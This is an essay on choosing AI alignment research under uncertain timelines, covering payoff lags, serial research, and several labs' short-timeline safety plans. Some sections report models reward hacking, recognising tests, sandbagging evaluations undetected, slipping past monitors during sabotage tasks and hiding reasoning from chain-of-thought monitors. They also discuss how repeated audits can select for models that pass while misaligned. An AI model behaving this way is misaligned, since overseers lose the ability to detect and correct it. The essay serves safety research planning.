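Course setting is still worthwhile. If a group has 24 months left and spends one of them choosing a better project, it benefits if the new project is more than about 4% better. After a three-month review, the new project would need to be about 14% better. Self-improvement is still worthwhile only if it soon saves more time than it takes, as a week spent automating experiments might.

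Ord's advice holds even if his dates were somewhat off. If AI arrives in 2028, someone who followed the advice in 2014 will have had 14 years of growth, which multiplies the original effort by about 23 at 25% a year, or by 3.8 at 10%. In 2026 a forum editor featured the essay again and asked whether the community should have done more to build funding, influence and general skills. One reader replied that other work had repeatedly drained talent from promising growth projects, which is only one person's impression but is consistent with these growth figures.

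### The chance of finishing in time

A project whose results nobody can use before AI arrives has missed its deadline. The chance that it meets the deadline is

1 − P(AI arrives within the project's payoff lag).

Ord estimates how the chance of AI coming early affects the value of writing a book. He allows five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication, and let it have some effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. He used to think there was no time left for another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

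Greenblatt's forecast is less favourable, with a 25% chance of automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. On those figures, a project with a lag of two and a half years keeps 75% of its value, and one with a lag of five years keeps 50%.

The 80% and the 50% aren't directly comparable, because Ord is forecasting transformative AI and Greenblatt is forecasting an earlier milestone, automated AI research. If transformative AI comes a year after that milestone, a five-year project fails only if AI research is automated within four years. The probability of that is about 40%, assuming Greenblatt's forecast rises steadily between his two points. The project then keeps 60% of its value, and the remaining gap between 60% and 80% is a real disagreement about dates. The equal mixture of forecasts from earlier, which concerns AI that could take over, gives nearly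 the same result, about 59% for a five-year project that starts in late 2026.

A loss of 20–50% is often smaller than the difference in quality between two projects. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times as good as the next. On Greenblatt's figures, a five-year project has to be twice as good as one that produces results immediately. A project that misses the deadline may still keep some of its value, since AI systems might continue the work, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues.

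The calculation gives a project that finishes a month before AI arrives the same value as one that finishes ten years before. This is reasonable for a tool that only has to work on one decisive release, or for evidence that informs a single vote, but wrong for researchers, institutions and tests that do some good every year. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in four, six or 12 years, and a student can choose a two-year training programme or a five-year doctorate.

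| | AI in 4 years | AI in 6 years | AI in 12 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work after two-year training | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Years of work after five-year doctorate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2.7 |

The doctorate has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time but leaves only half as many years of work. Unless the student does valuable research during the degree, it would have to make them twice as useful each year to make up for the lost years.

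### Research that more people cannot speed up

Hiring can shorten the lag only for work that people can do in parallel. Suppose a project needs 12 researcher-years of work that any number of people can share, followed by three years of steps that must happen in order. With N researchers, it takes 12/N + 3 years. If the project starts in late 2026, the equal mixture of forecasts gives the following chances.

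| Researchers | Time needed | Chance that AI arrives after it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 years | 44% |
| 6 | 5 years | 59% |
| 12 | 4 years | 63% |
| No limit | 3 years | 68% |

The first four extra researchers add about 15 percentage points, and the next six add only four points. After that, the group would gain more by shortening the three years of serial work.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment is most short of time for serial research, the work that must be done in sequence. In his toy model in *A note about differential technological development*, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could finish at the same time. The other 100 consist of four strands of 25 years each, which can't be shortened by hiring more people. If AGI is 26 years away, the strands can be finished with a year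 to spare. Research that completed all 900 parallel years but brought AGI two years closer would leave the four strands a year short. Soares was arguing against alignment projects that also speed up AI, but the model applies equally to choosing which projects to start first.

He considers research more parallel the closer it is to observing how current models behave, because many people can make observations at once. He considers theoretical work on minds and optimisation the most serial. He argues that a field sometimes has to train a new generation of researchers on a half-right framework before anyone both knows enough to see its flaws and is young enough to replace it. If alignment has to go through this three times, he doesn't think five years could be enough, however many people join.

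One reader objected that all of Soares's examples were mathematical or theoretical, whereas engineers can divide up their work, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that a huge number of engineers could help once somebody has a framework. A third thought that Soares's conclusion holds if success requires a complete theory, but may not if a less rigorous "craft" is good enough for AI at roughly human level. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already believe that alignment needs deep theory.

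Ord accepted that serial depth is a reason to do some research early, but he doubted that the chain of dependent steps is long. The examples he found in the business literature seemed to need a couple of years of lead time at most. If alignment is similar, a group preparing for 2040 could leave much of its specific research until the late 2030s, when it could target it better.

Neither estimate is based on alignment research. A business usually knows what it is building, so its projects are a poor guide to how long it takes to invent a concept. Soares chose 25 years for a toy model and calls even that optimistic, but his evidence is a handful of famous discoveries, which leaves out all the people who worked as long and found nothing. One of those discoveries, general relativity, took Einstein about eight years (1907 to 1915), far longer than Ord's couple of years and about a third of Soares's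 25.

Working out an idea takes only part of the time a project needs. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Byrnes accepts that some safety work, such as testing each line of the final AI system's code, must wait until that system exists, but he warns against leaving too much until then. Counterintuitive ideas, such as his examples of evolution and plate tectonics, can take years to win agreement after someone has worked them out. People need time to build and debug complex tools. A sudden burst of hiring also brings in weaker candidates or people who still need training. These delays affect practical projects too, so a group that would need only two years to do the research may have to start well over two years before the results are needed.

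Even experiments have some serial depth. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but parts of each training run have to wait for earlier parts. He also argues that better technology can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work together. For instance, a factory with an accurate simulator can test several changes at once. Alignment researchers could similarly build a shared set of test models early, so that later teams don't have to wait for one another.

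Trammell says that how far research can run in parallel "has barely been studied", and proposes measuring it by giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period. Until someone measures it for alignment, Ord's figure of a couple of years is a reasonable starting assumption for engineering projects. For theory, a group can try several lengths of time and see whether its choice changes.

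### Transfer between early and late arrival

A project can also finish too early. The deception tool would be ready for AI that arrives in 2029, but it may be of little use if AI arrives in 2040. Transfer is the share of a project's value that remains if AI arrives at a different time than the project was planned for. A group can estimate it by valuing every project under every arrival date.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, an essay for people entering the field, describes a simpler method. Each person estimates how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, makes the best plan for each date, and estimates how much good that plan would do if AGI came then. They multiply each plan's value by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. This leaves out what the 2027 plan would achieve if AGI came in 2042. A commenter pointed out that the method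 also undervalues projects that produce evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a plan for a known date has no use for such evidence.

Suppose the deception tool is worth 10 units if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late, while the theory is worth 1 unit if AI comes early and 12 if it comes late. The tool is the better choice if the probability of early arrival is above 40%. That threshold would rise to 50% if the tool were worth only 3 units when AI comes late, and to 57% if it were worth nothing. Transfer, meaning how much of the tool's value remains if AI comes late, therefore matters most to a group whose probability of early arrival is near 50%. The units already include leverage, so multiplying by it again would count it twice.

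Greenblatt expects short-timeline work in most areas to transfer "pretty well" to long timelines, and thinks transfer in the other direction usually looks worse in practice. An obvious reason is that people who build a quick tool can finish it and start something else if AI comes late, whereas people who start a ten-year theory won't have time to do either if AI comes early.

Forethought agrees that many strategies help on a range of dates, but disputes the common view that all long-timeline work can be "costlessly deferred" until it is clear that AI will be late. One of its examples is supporting political candidates for state or junior national offices. Candidates may use these offices to reach more influential ones, and a donor who starts in 2033 can't make up for the missed years.

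Greenblatt and Forethought could both be right, because how much value a project keeps if AI arrives late is a separate question from how much it loses if the project is delayed. The loss from delay also varies between projects. Under the equal mixture, a six-year research programme has a 54% chance of finishing in time if it starts in late 2026 and about 48% if it starts two years later, which is a moderate loss. A training programme that grows 25% a year loses more, because a two-year delay leaves it 36% smaller at every later date. If it grew 10% a year, it would be 17% smaller.

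Greenblatt's claim is weakest for work tied to today's models. If a tool finished in 2028 loses 10% of its remaining value each year, it keeps 48% by 2035 and 17% by 2045. At 20% a year, it keeps 21% by 2035 and 2% by 2045. Nobody knows the rate, and it probably isn't steady, because a new model design could make a tool useless within a year. The tool itself may therefore transfer badly, but the skills of the people who built it are likely to last longer, as the Google DeepMind interpretability team found when it changed direction. A group that disbands when the tool is finished loses much of the transfer that Greenblatt expects.

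Short-timeline work can also do harm if AI comes late. Greenblatt thinks this is usually not a serious problem but is still worth considering. Ord is more worried about credibility. If a group persuades a regulator to act by arguing that AI will be dangerous by 2028, the regulator may not listen to it in 2035. The group can reduce this risk by publishing its probabilities.

### Typical lags, serial depth and transfer

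Few people have recorded how long alignment projects take to produce useful results, so a group has to rely on scattered cases. METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic suggests that a small team can assess a developer within a few months, once it has access. Fixed tests can go out of date quickly, as FrontierMath did in 2026.

The evidence on how long it takes to train a researcher is mixed. According to a comment on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, a few newcomers made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. Several respected senior researchers had only a few years of research experience. These are successful cases, so a typical trainee probably takes longer.

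Doctorates are slower, partly because of the academic calendar. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns applicants that they will wait almost a year to start, and the degree usually takes three to six years. But doctoral students can produce some useful research well before they graduate. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* recommends a doctorate for people who want to lead their own line of research, and says that future research engineers will learn to run experiments faster on a good team. The delay is also worse for some people than for others. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation, advises people to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks, since a new graduate has far less leverage than a senior official.

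For organisations, the best evidence is a success story. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. Most new organisations don't last that long, and a small research group could produce useful results much sooner.

Each lag below is the time from the start of a project to the first use of its results. The lags are judgements except where the last column gives evidence, and all the ratings for serial depth and transfer are judgements.

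| Project type | Payoff lag | Serial depth | Transfer if AI comes later than planned | Evidence for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing tools | Perhaps months inside a developer, about three years for an outside group | Moderate, because trials have to wait for new models | Low for the tool, high for the team's skills | No measurements; the three years come from the deception-tool example |
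| Evaluations | Months | Low | Low for a fixed test, higher for methods and working relationships | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, a single case |
| Theory | Five years to several decades | High | High if its assumptions still hold | Einstein's eight years; Soares's 25 is an assumption |
| Researcher training | One year for a few people, longer for most | Low for a contributor, higher for a research lead | High | A commenter's report of some successful newcomers |
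| Doctorates | Four to seven years to the degree, less for the first papers | Moderate, because of fixed stages and start dates | High, especially for future research leads | Almost a year from application to start, plus the usual length of the degree |
| New organisations | Two to ten years | Moderate to high | High if the organisation can change direction | Giving What We Can, a successful case outside alignment |

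## Choosing work that helps if advanced AI arrives within a few years

A group that expects advanced AI within a few years has to work mostly with existing methods, because it has no time to invent new ones and persuade developers to adopt them. It usually tries to catch misaligned models and limit the damage they can do. It gives up most research into why a model is safe, since the answer would probably come too late. Researchers at Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan of this kind in 2025, and some of their assumptions have already been tested against the models of 2026.

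### Hobbhahn's minimum plan

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) describes the least that a company should do if it expects to build AGI by 2027 and would delay by at most three months to make it safe. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers would not accept). His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He called the essay low-effort and hoped that others would write better plans.

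The company has two minimum goals. The first is to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Otherwise nobody can guarantee that the other safeguards are in use. Hobbhahn asked for at least SL4, the second-highest of five security levels in a report on securing model weights. The second goal is to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, does not scheme successfully. The company would use this AI to help make its successors safe, so sabotage by it could undermine all the later work.

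Hobbhahn deliberately assumed little progress on safety. Researchers would have somewhat better versions of today's tools but no breakthrough, governments would pass no major new laws or treaties, and the basic design of AI models would stay the same. He then sorted the work into two layers, the first essential and the second important but less urgent.

| Layer | Work | What Hobbhahn asked for |
|---|---|---|
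| First | Readable reasoning | Developers accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses, and five times in high-stakes ones, to keep it |
| First | Monitoring | A full team at every developer, running many cheap monitors all the time |
| First | Control | Safeguards that work even if the model is scheming, tried on the developer's most advanced agents |
| First | Understanding scheming | Better detection, and a search of 100 million real responses for signs of it |
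| First | Evaluations | Tests of whether monitoring and control work, with at least as much effort as the methods themselves |
| First | Security | Protection of weights and research secrets, and early access to new models for the security team |
| Second | Better alignment methods | Training that keeps models willing to accept correction |
| Second | Interpretability and oversight | Continued basic research, and trials of existing methods on realistic tasks |
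| Second | Openness and safety culture | Published plans, and leaders who agree on what evidence would make them pause |

Much of the first layer depends on whether people can read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, working through a problem in text before they answer. If this text is readable and reflects the real reasons for the model's actions, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on detailed monitoring of its reasoning and actions. If it isn't or doesn't, he would rely mainly on control. In both cases, the other method would be the backup.

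He put interpretability and oversight in the second layer because he considered it too risky to work out the fundamentals first. He expected them to supply supporting evidence at best. He also wondered whether researchers should write 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, though he had not thought this through.

Hobbhahn himself pointed out some of the plan's weaknesses. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to give anything up for readable reasoning. Nobody had shown that the different defences fail in different cases, so he proposed checking whether monitors that read a model's text miss the same things as monitors that examine its internals. He also thought companies probably could not reach SL5, the highest security level, within two or three years and would have to choose which parts to build.

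### Objections in the comments

One commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not react in time, and so leaves out work that could make them react. They suggested explaining the risks to senior policymakers, preparing governments for emergencies, and deciding what the other companies should do if one gains an insurmountable lead. Hobbhahn's first layer includes demonstrations that might persuade politicians, but he treats them as part of evaluation research and has no plan for what politicians should do next.

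Another reader wanted more attention to alignment itself, because control helps only until it fails, and evaluations help only if a company stops using a model that does badly on them. A company racing its competitors might see clear signs of scheming and keep using the model. This objection is hard to answer with better tools, because the decision to stop belongs to the company's leaders, as in the deception-tool example.

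Others doubted that one careful company could protect everybody. One warned that the most capable states could still steal weights protected at SL4 if they made it a priority. Another noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 only nine weeks after o1 came out. If rivals are that close, a careful company has about nine weeks to use its lead before a careless one catches up.

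A reader who broadly liked the plan objected to the claim that leaving out any part of the first layer would very likely be catastrophic. The reader thought faithful, readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to catch scheming in the first AI that speeds up alignment research. Hobbhahn replied that he meant the risk would be higher than humanity should accept, which is a much weaker claim. If each part lowers the risk somewhat, a small group can do useful work on one part, such as a good monitor, even if nobody completes the others.

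### Anthropic's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic alignment researcher, explains how a developer might proceed without a deep understanding of alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

The developer starts with a pretrained model and trains it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points during this training, staff audit the model with many methods at once, such as examining its internals and questioning it outside its usual assistant role. If they find a warning sign, they look for an approximate cause, perhaps by reading the training logs, testing versions saved earlier in the run, or doing small experiments. They then go back as far as necessary, change the training and try again. They try to remove the cause because training only against the first symptom might teach the model to hide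 the problem.

The developer repeats this loop until the audits find no more warning signs. If attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plan and tries to explain why alignment looks intractable. Staff keep monitoring the model after release, including release to the company's own researchers. If they find a serious warning sign, they go back to look for the cause.

Anthropic's example is Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, where the model earned its reward without properly doing the task. Changes to the training solved only part of the problem. The loop ended when Anthropic judged that releasing the model was worthwhile overall despite the remaining reward hacking, and competition could easily influence such a judgment.

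### What the bumpers depend on

The essay's main premise is that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The essay also assumes that ordinary training could produce a misaligned model, that existing methods can align early AGI under good conditions, and that alignment theory will not soon allow researchers to predict whether a particular attempt will work. Researchers who take this approach therefore give up most of the chance to make a confident, principled case that a model is safe.

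The essay's evidence for detection includes a trial in which several independent methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests had missed. The essay adds that researchers had seen essentially no naturally misaligned models that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. This is weaker support than it sounds, because researchers would not have identified a model that fooled every test as misaligned. The premise about theory is less controversial, and Soares's argument about serial research supports it, although he would not conclude that trial and error can replace the missing theory.

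No single method is reliable enough, so the plan needs about half a dozen that are largely independent. Suppose six checks each miss half of all misaligned models. If they fail independently, all six miss a given model with a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. But if one misaligned model in ten can recognise tests well enough to pass all six, the combined miss rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/64 = 0.114,

or about 11%. The shared weakness makes the set about seven times worse, and adding more checks with the same weakness would barely help.

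Repeating the loop creates selection pressure on the tests, because each time the developer rejects a model and trains another, the model it finally accepts is a little more likely to be good at passing audits without being aligned. The danger also depends on how often training succeeds. With the 11% miss rate, and assuming that aligned models always pass, about 3% of the models that pass are misaligned if four in five attempts produce an aligned model. If only one attempt in five does, the figure is 31%, and it would rise to 62% if repeated rounds also raised the share of misaligned models that can pass everything from 10% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic couldn't give a firm limit on the number of rounds. The essay suggests that excellent, varied checks might still work after thousands of rounds, while two or three checks could fail after a handful.

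Developers can test the checks by asking a separate team to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. If the team succeeds, the checks need to be improved. Developers learn less if the team fails, because there are many kinds of misaligned model it didn't try.

According to the essay, the approach will probably fail once AI is far beyond human level. Existing methods may no longer align such systems, so the loop might never finish. If it did, the model might have passed the tests in a way that no human tester could imagine. The plan is meant to last only until early AGI can do much of the safety research. Even before then, warning signs may be ambiguous, and each new attempt may require a developer to discard an expensive training run.

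### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind accepts a similar trade-off for a different reason. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will exist by 2030. They therefore want safety measures to be "anytime", meaning that a developer could put them in place quickly whenever needed. They recognise that some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time.

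The resulting plan has two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case this fails, the developer also restricts the model's access and monitors what it does, as it would with an employee it didn't trust. Shah and colleagues warn that a developer may not want to train a model against its own monitor, since the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic worries that selection pressure could cause the same problem more slowly.

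Google DeepMind also assumes that developers will keep building AI within the current paradigm, which it defines broadly as using more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the research would become less relevant, as would the danger it addresses. If a different paradigm replaces it, the company would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. Its evidence for this assumption covers only about five years, to 2030, and so gives little support to someone planning for 2040.

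Shah and colleagues also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a similar jump in the computing power and research effort behind them. This lets them put off addressing some dangers, including those specific to superintelligence, until they have better evidence. But they also think AI could greatly speed up AI research, in which case several generations of models might arrive within months. Even if each model improved only gradually on the last, human researchers would then have little time to respond, and they would need AI to speed up safety research too.

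Shah and colleagues say their preference suits the main safety plan of a leading developer. They still think it is worth funding slower research, such as agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods. An outside group that copied the developer's priorities would add to work the developer already has a strong reason to do.

### Astra and the loss of readable reasoning

The reasoning that Hobbhahn most wanted to preserve became harder to use in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got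 past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text.

OpenAI emphasised that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the model's system card, or safety report, saying that the company's standard evaluations also showed a decline. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of output.

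The decline in detection also makes signs of better alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor caught 80% of the older model's bad behaviour but only 40% of Astra's, it would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models behaved equally badly. The true fall in detection may be much smaller, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but a developer can't take fewer flags as proof of better behaviour when its monitor has become weaker.

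OpenAI had some warning. In mid-2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Hobbhahn had asked developers to disclose such a change quickly and adjust their research priorities. OpenAI did publish its results, and concluded that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

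Astra's design may make this more urgent. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more work internally before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were alarmed that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until humans could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Their concern was not necessarily that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

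A group that cites "no paradigm change" in its theory of change should say which feature of today's models it needs. Looped Transformers still fit Google DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm, but the bumpers essay relied on the narrower assumption that models would not do much more reasoning internally than they did in 2025. Google DeepMind also set aside the danger that a model's goals might drift as it reasons, partly because current designs limited how much reasoning could happen in sequence. Nobody has shown that Astra's loops remove either protection.

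Hobbhahn's plan is more robust to the change than a project that only monitors models' reasoning, because he named control as the main defence if reasoning stopped being readable. The narrower project has an extra condition for success, which is that reasoning stays readable. If a group gives that a 50% chance of lasting until the dangerous model arrives, the project loses half its expected value unless part of it also works on actions or internals.

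### What audits caught and missed

Anthropic's system cards show parts of the bumpers approach in use. One card includes reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and an automated audit of behaviour. In tests, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes lied by omission (dave-engineer, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*). Anthropic investigated this by studying the model's internals, which matches the approach's step of tracing a cause after a warning sign.

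The Sonnet 4.5 audit is better evidence for using several methods, because a developer with only behavioural tests would have missed the problem. But system cards can list only the problems somebody found, so nobody can tell from them what share of problems the audits catch.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty but gives three reasons why its audits may miss things. Some reasoning never appears in the text, the model may recognise tests more often than the card estimates, and most of the AI evaluators come from the same model family as the model they judge. The essay argues that some of the card's conclusions are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The last concern is especially serious for the bumpers approach, because six audits by closely related models may share blind spots, like the six checks in the example above.

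Audits can also show better alignment while the risk increases. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, which summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If harmful actions become half as common but each does five times as much damage, the expected harm is 2.5 times as high.

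Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the company still rated the risk higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. These are Anthropic's own judgements, but they suggest that a good audit result does not prove that the alignment problem is becoming less urgent.

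Frequent releases limit how carefully anyone can audit a model. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two months after Opus 4.5, as Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. An auditing method that takes three months to run will not fit that schedule, even if it is the most accurate available.

### A checklist for short timelines

If AI arrives at the end of 2028 and users need a year to adopt a new method, a group that starts in late 2026 has about a year to produce something usable. The checklist applies this deadline to the two-year deception tool. It also includes a question about readable reasoning because of what happened with Astra.

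| Question | A good answer | The deception tool |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone use a result within about a year? | A working version by a stated date, even if the whole project takes longer | Only the 2027 prototype, since the finished tool comes in late 2028 |
| Who will adopt it? | A named team that has agreed to try it and can run it between releases | The developer's testing team, if the group has its agreement |
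| Does it need a new institution? | No, because existing staff or officials can act on the result | No, if the release manager can already delay a release |
| Will it work if nobody can read the model's reasoning? | Yes, at least in part | Only if it also examines actions or internals |

Policy work can qualify if it relies on institutions that already exist. A briefing for officials who already have the power to act could help within months, but a plan that depends on an international inspectorate must wait for governments to create it. Security work can be harder to classify because some protections take several years to develop. A group should include such a protection on this list only if a partial version would already make theft harder.

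A project that fails the first question may pass if the group makes it smaller. The deception-tool group could build only the part that checks a model's actions and give it to one testing team by mid-2027. If that part would be useless without the rest, the group is betting that advanced AI will arrive after 2028, and should compare the tool with other projects that make the same bet.

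## Deciding whether to support research that needs a decade

If the forecasts are weighted equally, a ten-year research programme that starts in late 2026 has a 41% chance of finishing before the arrival of AI that could take over. Supporters of such programmes think that is enough if the problem is important, and they doubt that quicker methods will still work on systems far beyond human level. Some also expect AIs to finish whatever research people leave undone. That would make the deadline much less important, but only if AIs can do this kind of research and people can tell when the research has gone wrong.

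### Why quicker methods might fail together

In 2026 Paul Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops mathematical methods for explaining how neural networks behave. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He considers the methods to have broken down if developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

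His main worry is that the methods could all fail at once. Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise well, but very capable models might learn to do whatever is rewarded, however developers set up the training. Others build monitors and controls, which stop helping once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. Better tests might still reveal a misaligned model, but the developer would have only the failing methods to fix it.

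Developers could also slow down. Christiano expects this to add months or years, but thinks they probably wouldn't delay for four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Immediate threats would occupy much of people's attention during the delay, and AI systems might still do poor conceptual work. He therefore wants researchers to prepare a backup method in advance.

Ord argued for postponing specific research because of nearsightedness, which Christiano thinks matters less now. In 2016 Christiano wrote down his best guess about how transformative AI would work, and he thinks it describes the AI of 2026 well. He expects even smaller changes between today's systems and broadly superhuman ones. But he is judging his own forecast, and someone whose 2016 forecast had failed would be less likely to mention it.

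Christiano also gives a reason not to do this research. Existing methods might be able to control superhuman AI in principle, but AI might still take over because developers use those methods badly. In that case, better monitoring would help, but a new theory might not. Although he is a leading supporter of ambitious theory, he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a little effort on the most promising fundamentally new methods.

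### What ARC and Wentworth hope to find

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A developer who tests a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights and how it learned them, without waiting to see a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, describes how researchers would watch training for new structure in the network, use that structure to improve their estimate of the failure rate, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

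The plan works only if every behaviour of a network has an explanation, which Christiano considers very likely, and if explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviours themselves, which he gives less than an even chance. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, but trained networks are much harder. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use structure for such estimates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

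A commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that a full explanation would be enough, because whether an action is aligned depends on what somebody wanted and on the circumstances, which aren't facts about the network. Christiano's approach is to ask the estimator how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong. He accepts that this wouldn't catch a takeover so thorough that investigators missed it.

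He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years would cut takeover risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. That makes the project easier to support despite its difficulty, because a funder might lose one year of work instead of ten.

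John Wentworth, who publishes an alignment plan around the end of each year, works on a different foundation. In *The Plan* (2025), he and David Lorell try to explain why some ways of summarising the world suit any observer. Their standard example is a gas in a box, where collisions between molecules quickly destroy all information except the gas's energy, volume and number of particles. A human and a superintelligence would therefore both have to describe the gas with those quantities. If the same is true of more complicated things, people could look for familiar concepts inside an AI and use them to give it a good goal.

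Wentworth chose this problem because he thinks many different plans get stuck on it. In *The Plan* (2023), he already described aiming at "robust" bottlenecks instead of trying to make one plan succeed. This is a sensible way to choose long-term research, since the result keeps some value if one plan fails. He also argues that engineers succeed by trial and error mostly where they already have a solid theory. If timelines are short, he would give some of the work to AI, but he expects human understanding to remain the limit, because someone has to tell real progress from slop. He therefore plans to keep working on foundations until very late.

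Wentworth's progress is harder to judge than ARC's. He and Lorell have a mathematical definition of information that many parts of a system share, and they describe the next step as "wide open". One reader thought they had built a general theory on too few examples, and that concepts such as humour may depend on having a human mind. Wentworth tests the mathematics on ordinary physical systems, which can show whether it describes a gas but not whether it will help to align an AI. But the field is neglected. *Natural abstractions*, a page on the *Shallow Review* website, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it, so one more would add a lot if the direction is right.

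### Unfinished research as a starting point for AI

In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov argued, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, that incomplete research is useful even if AI arrives soon. Once AI systems start to do alignment research, people can direct them to any line of research that someone has already explained clearly, but otherwise have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. A few years of human work on decision theory could therefore matter even if timelines are probably short and people alone would need decades to make it practical.

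Segerie replied that short timelines probably still make such research about ten times less useful. He agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but said its author could have spent the time on monitoring, testing current models, or policy. He added that if the paper's direction is wrong, AI researchers might entrench the mistake. He also suspected that the argument appeals to theorists because it justifies what they already do.

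The earlier comparison between the theory and the deception tool already assumed a loss close to Segerie's guess, and the tool was the better choice when the probability of early arrival was above 40%. If the unfinished theory kept half its value, that threshold would rise to 60%, and the two projects would have almost the same value under the equal mixture.

Segerie didn't calculate his factor, but a group can estimate its own by multiplying the probabilities of each step in the handoff. In an invented example, there is a 0.5 chance that somebody gives AI researchers the computing time to continue the theory, a 0.4 chance that the AI then finishes before the deadline, and a 0.5 chance that, if it does, people can tell whether the result is right. The product is 0.1, the same as Segerie's guess. A group that disagrees with Segerie should say which step it thinks is more likely to succeed.

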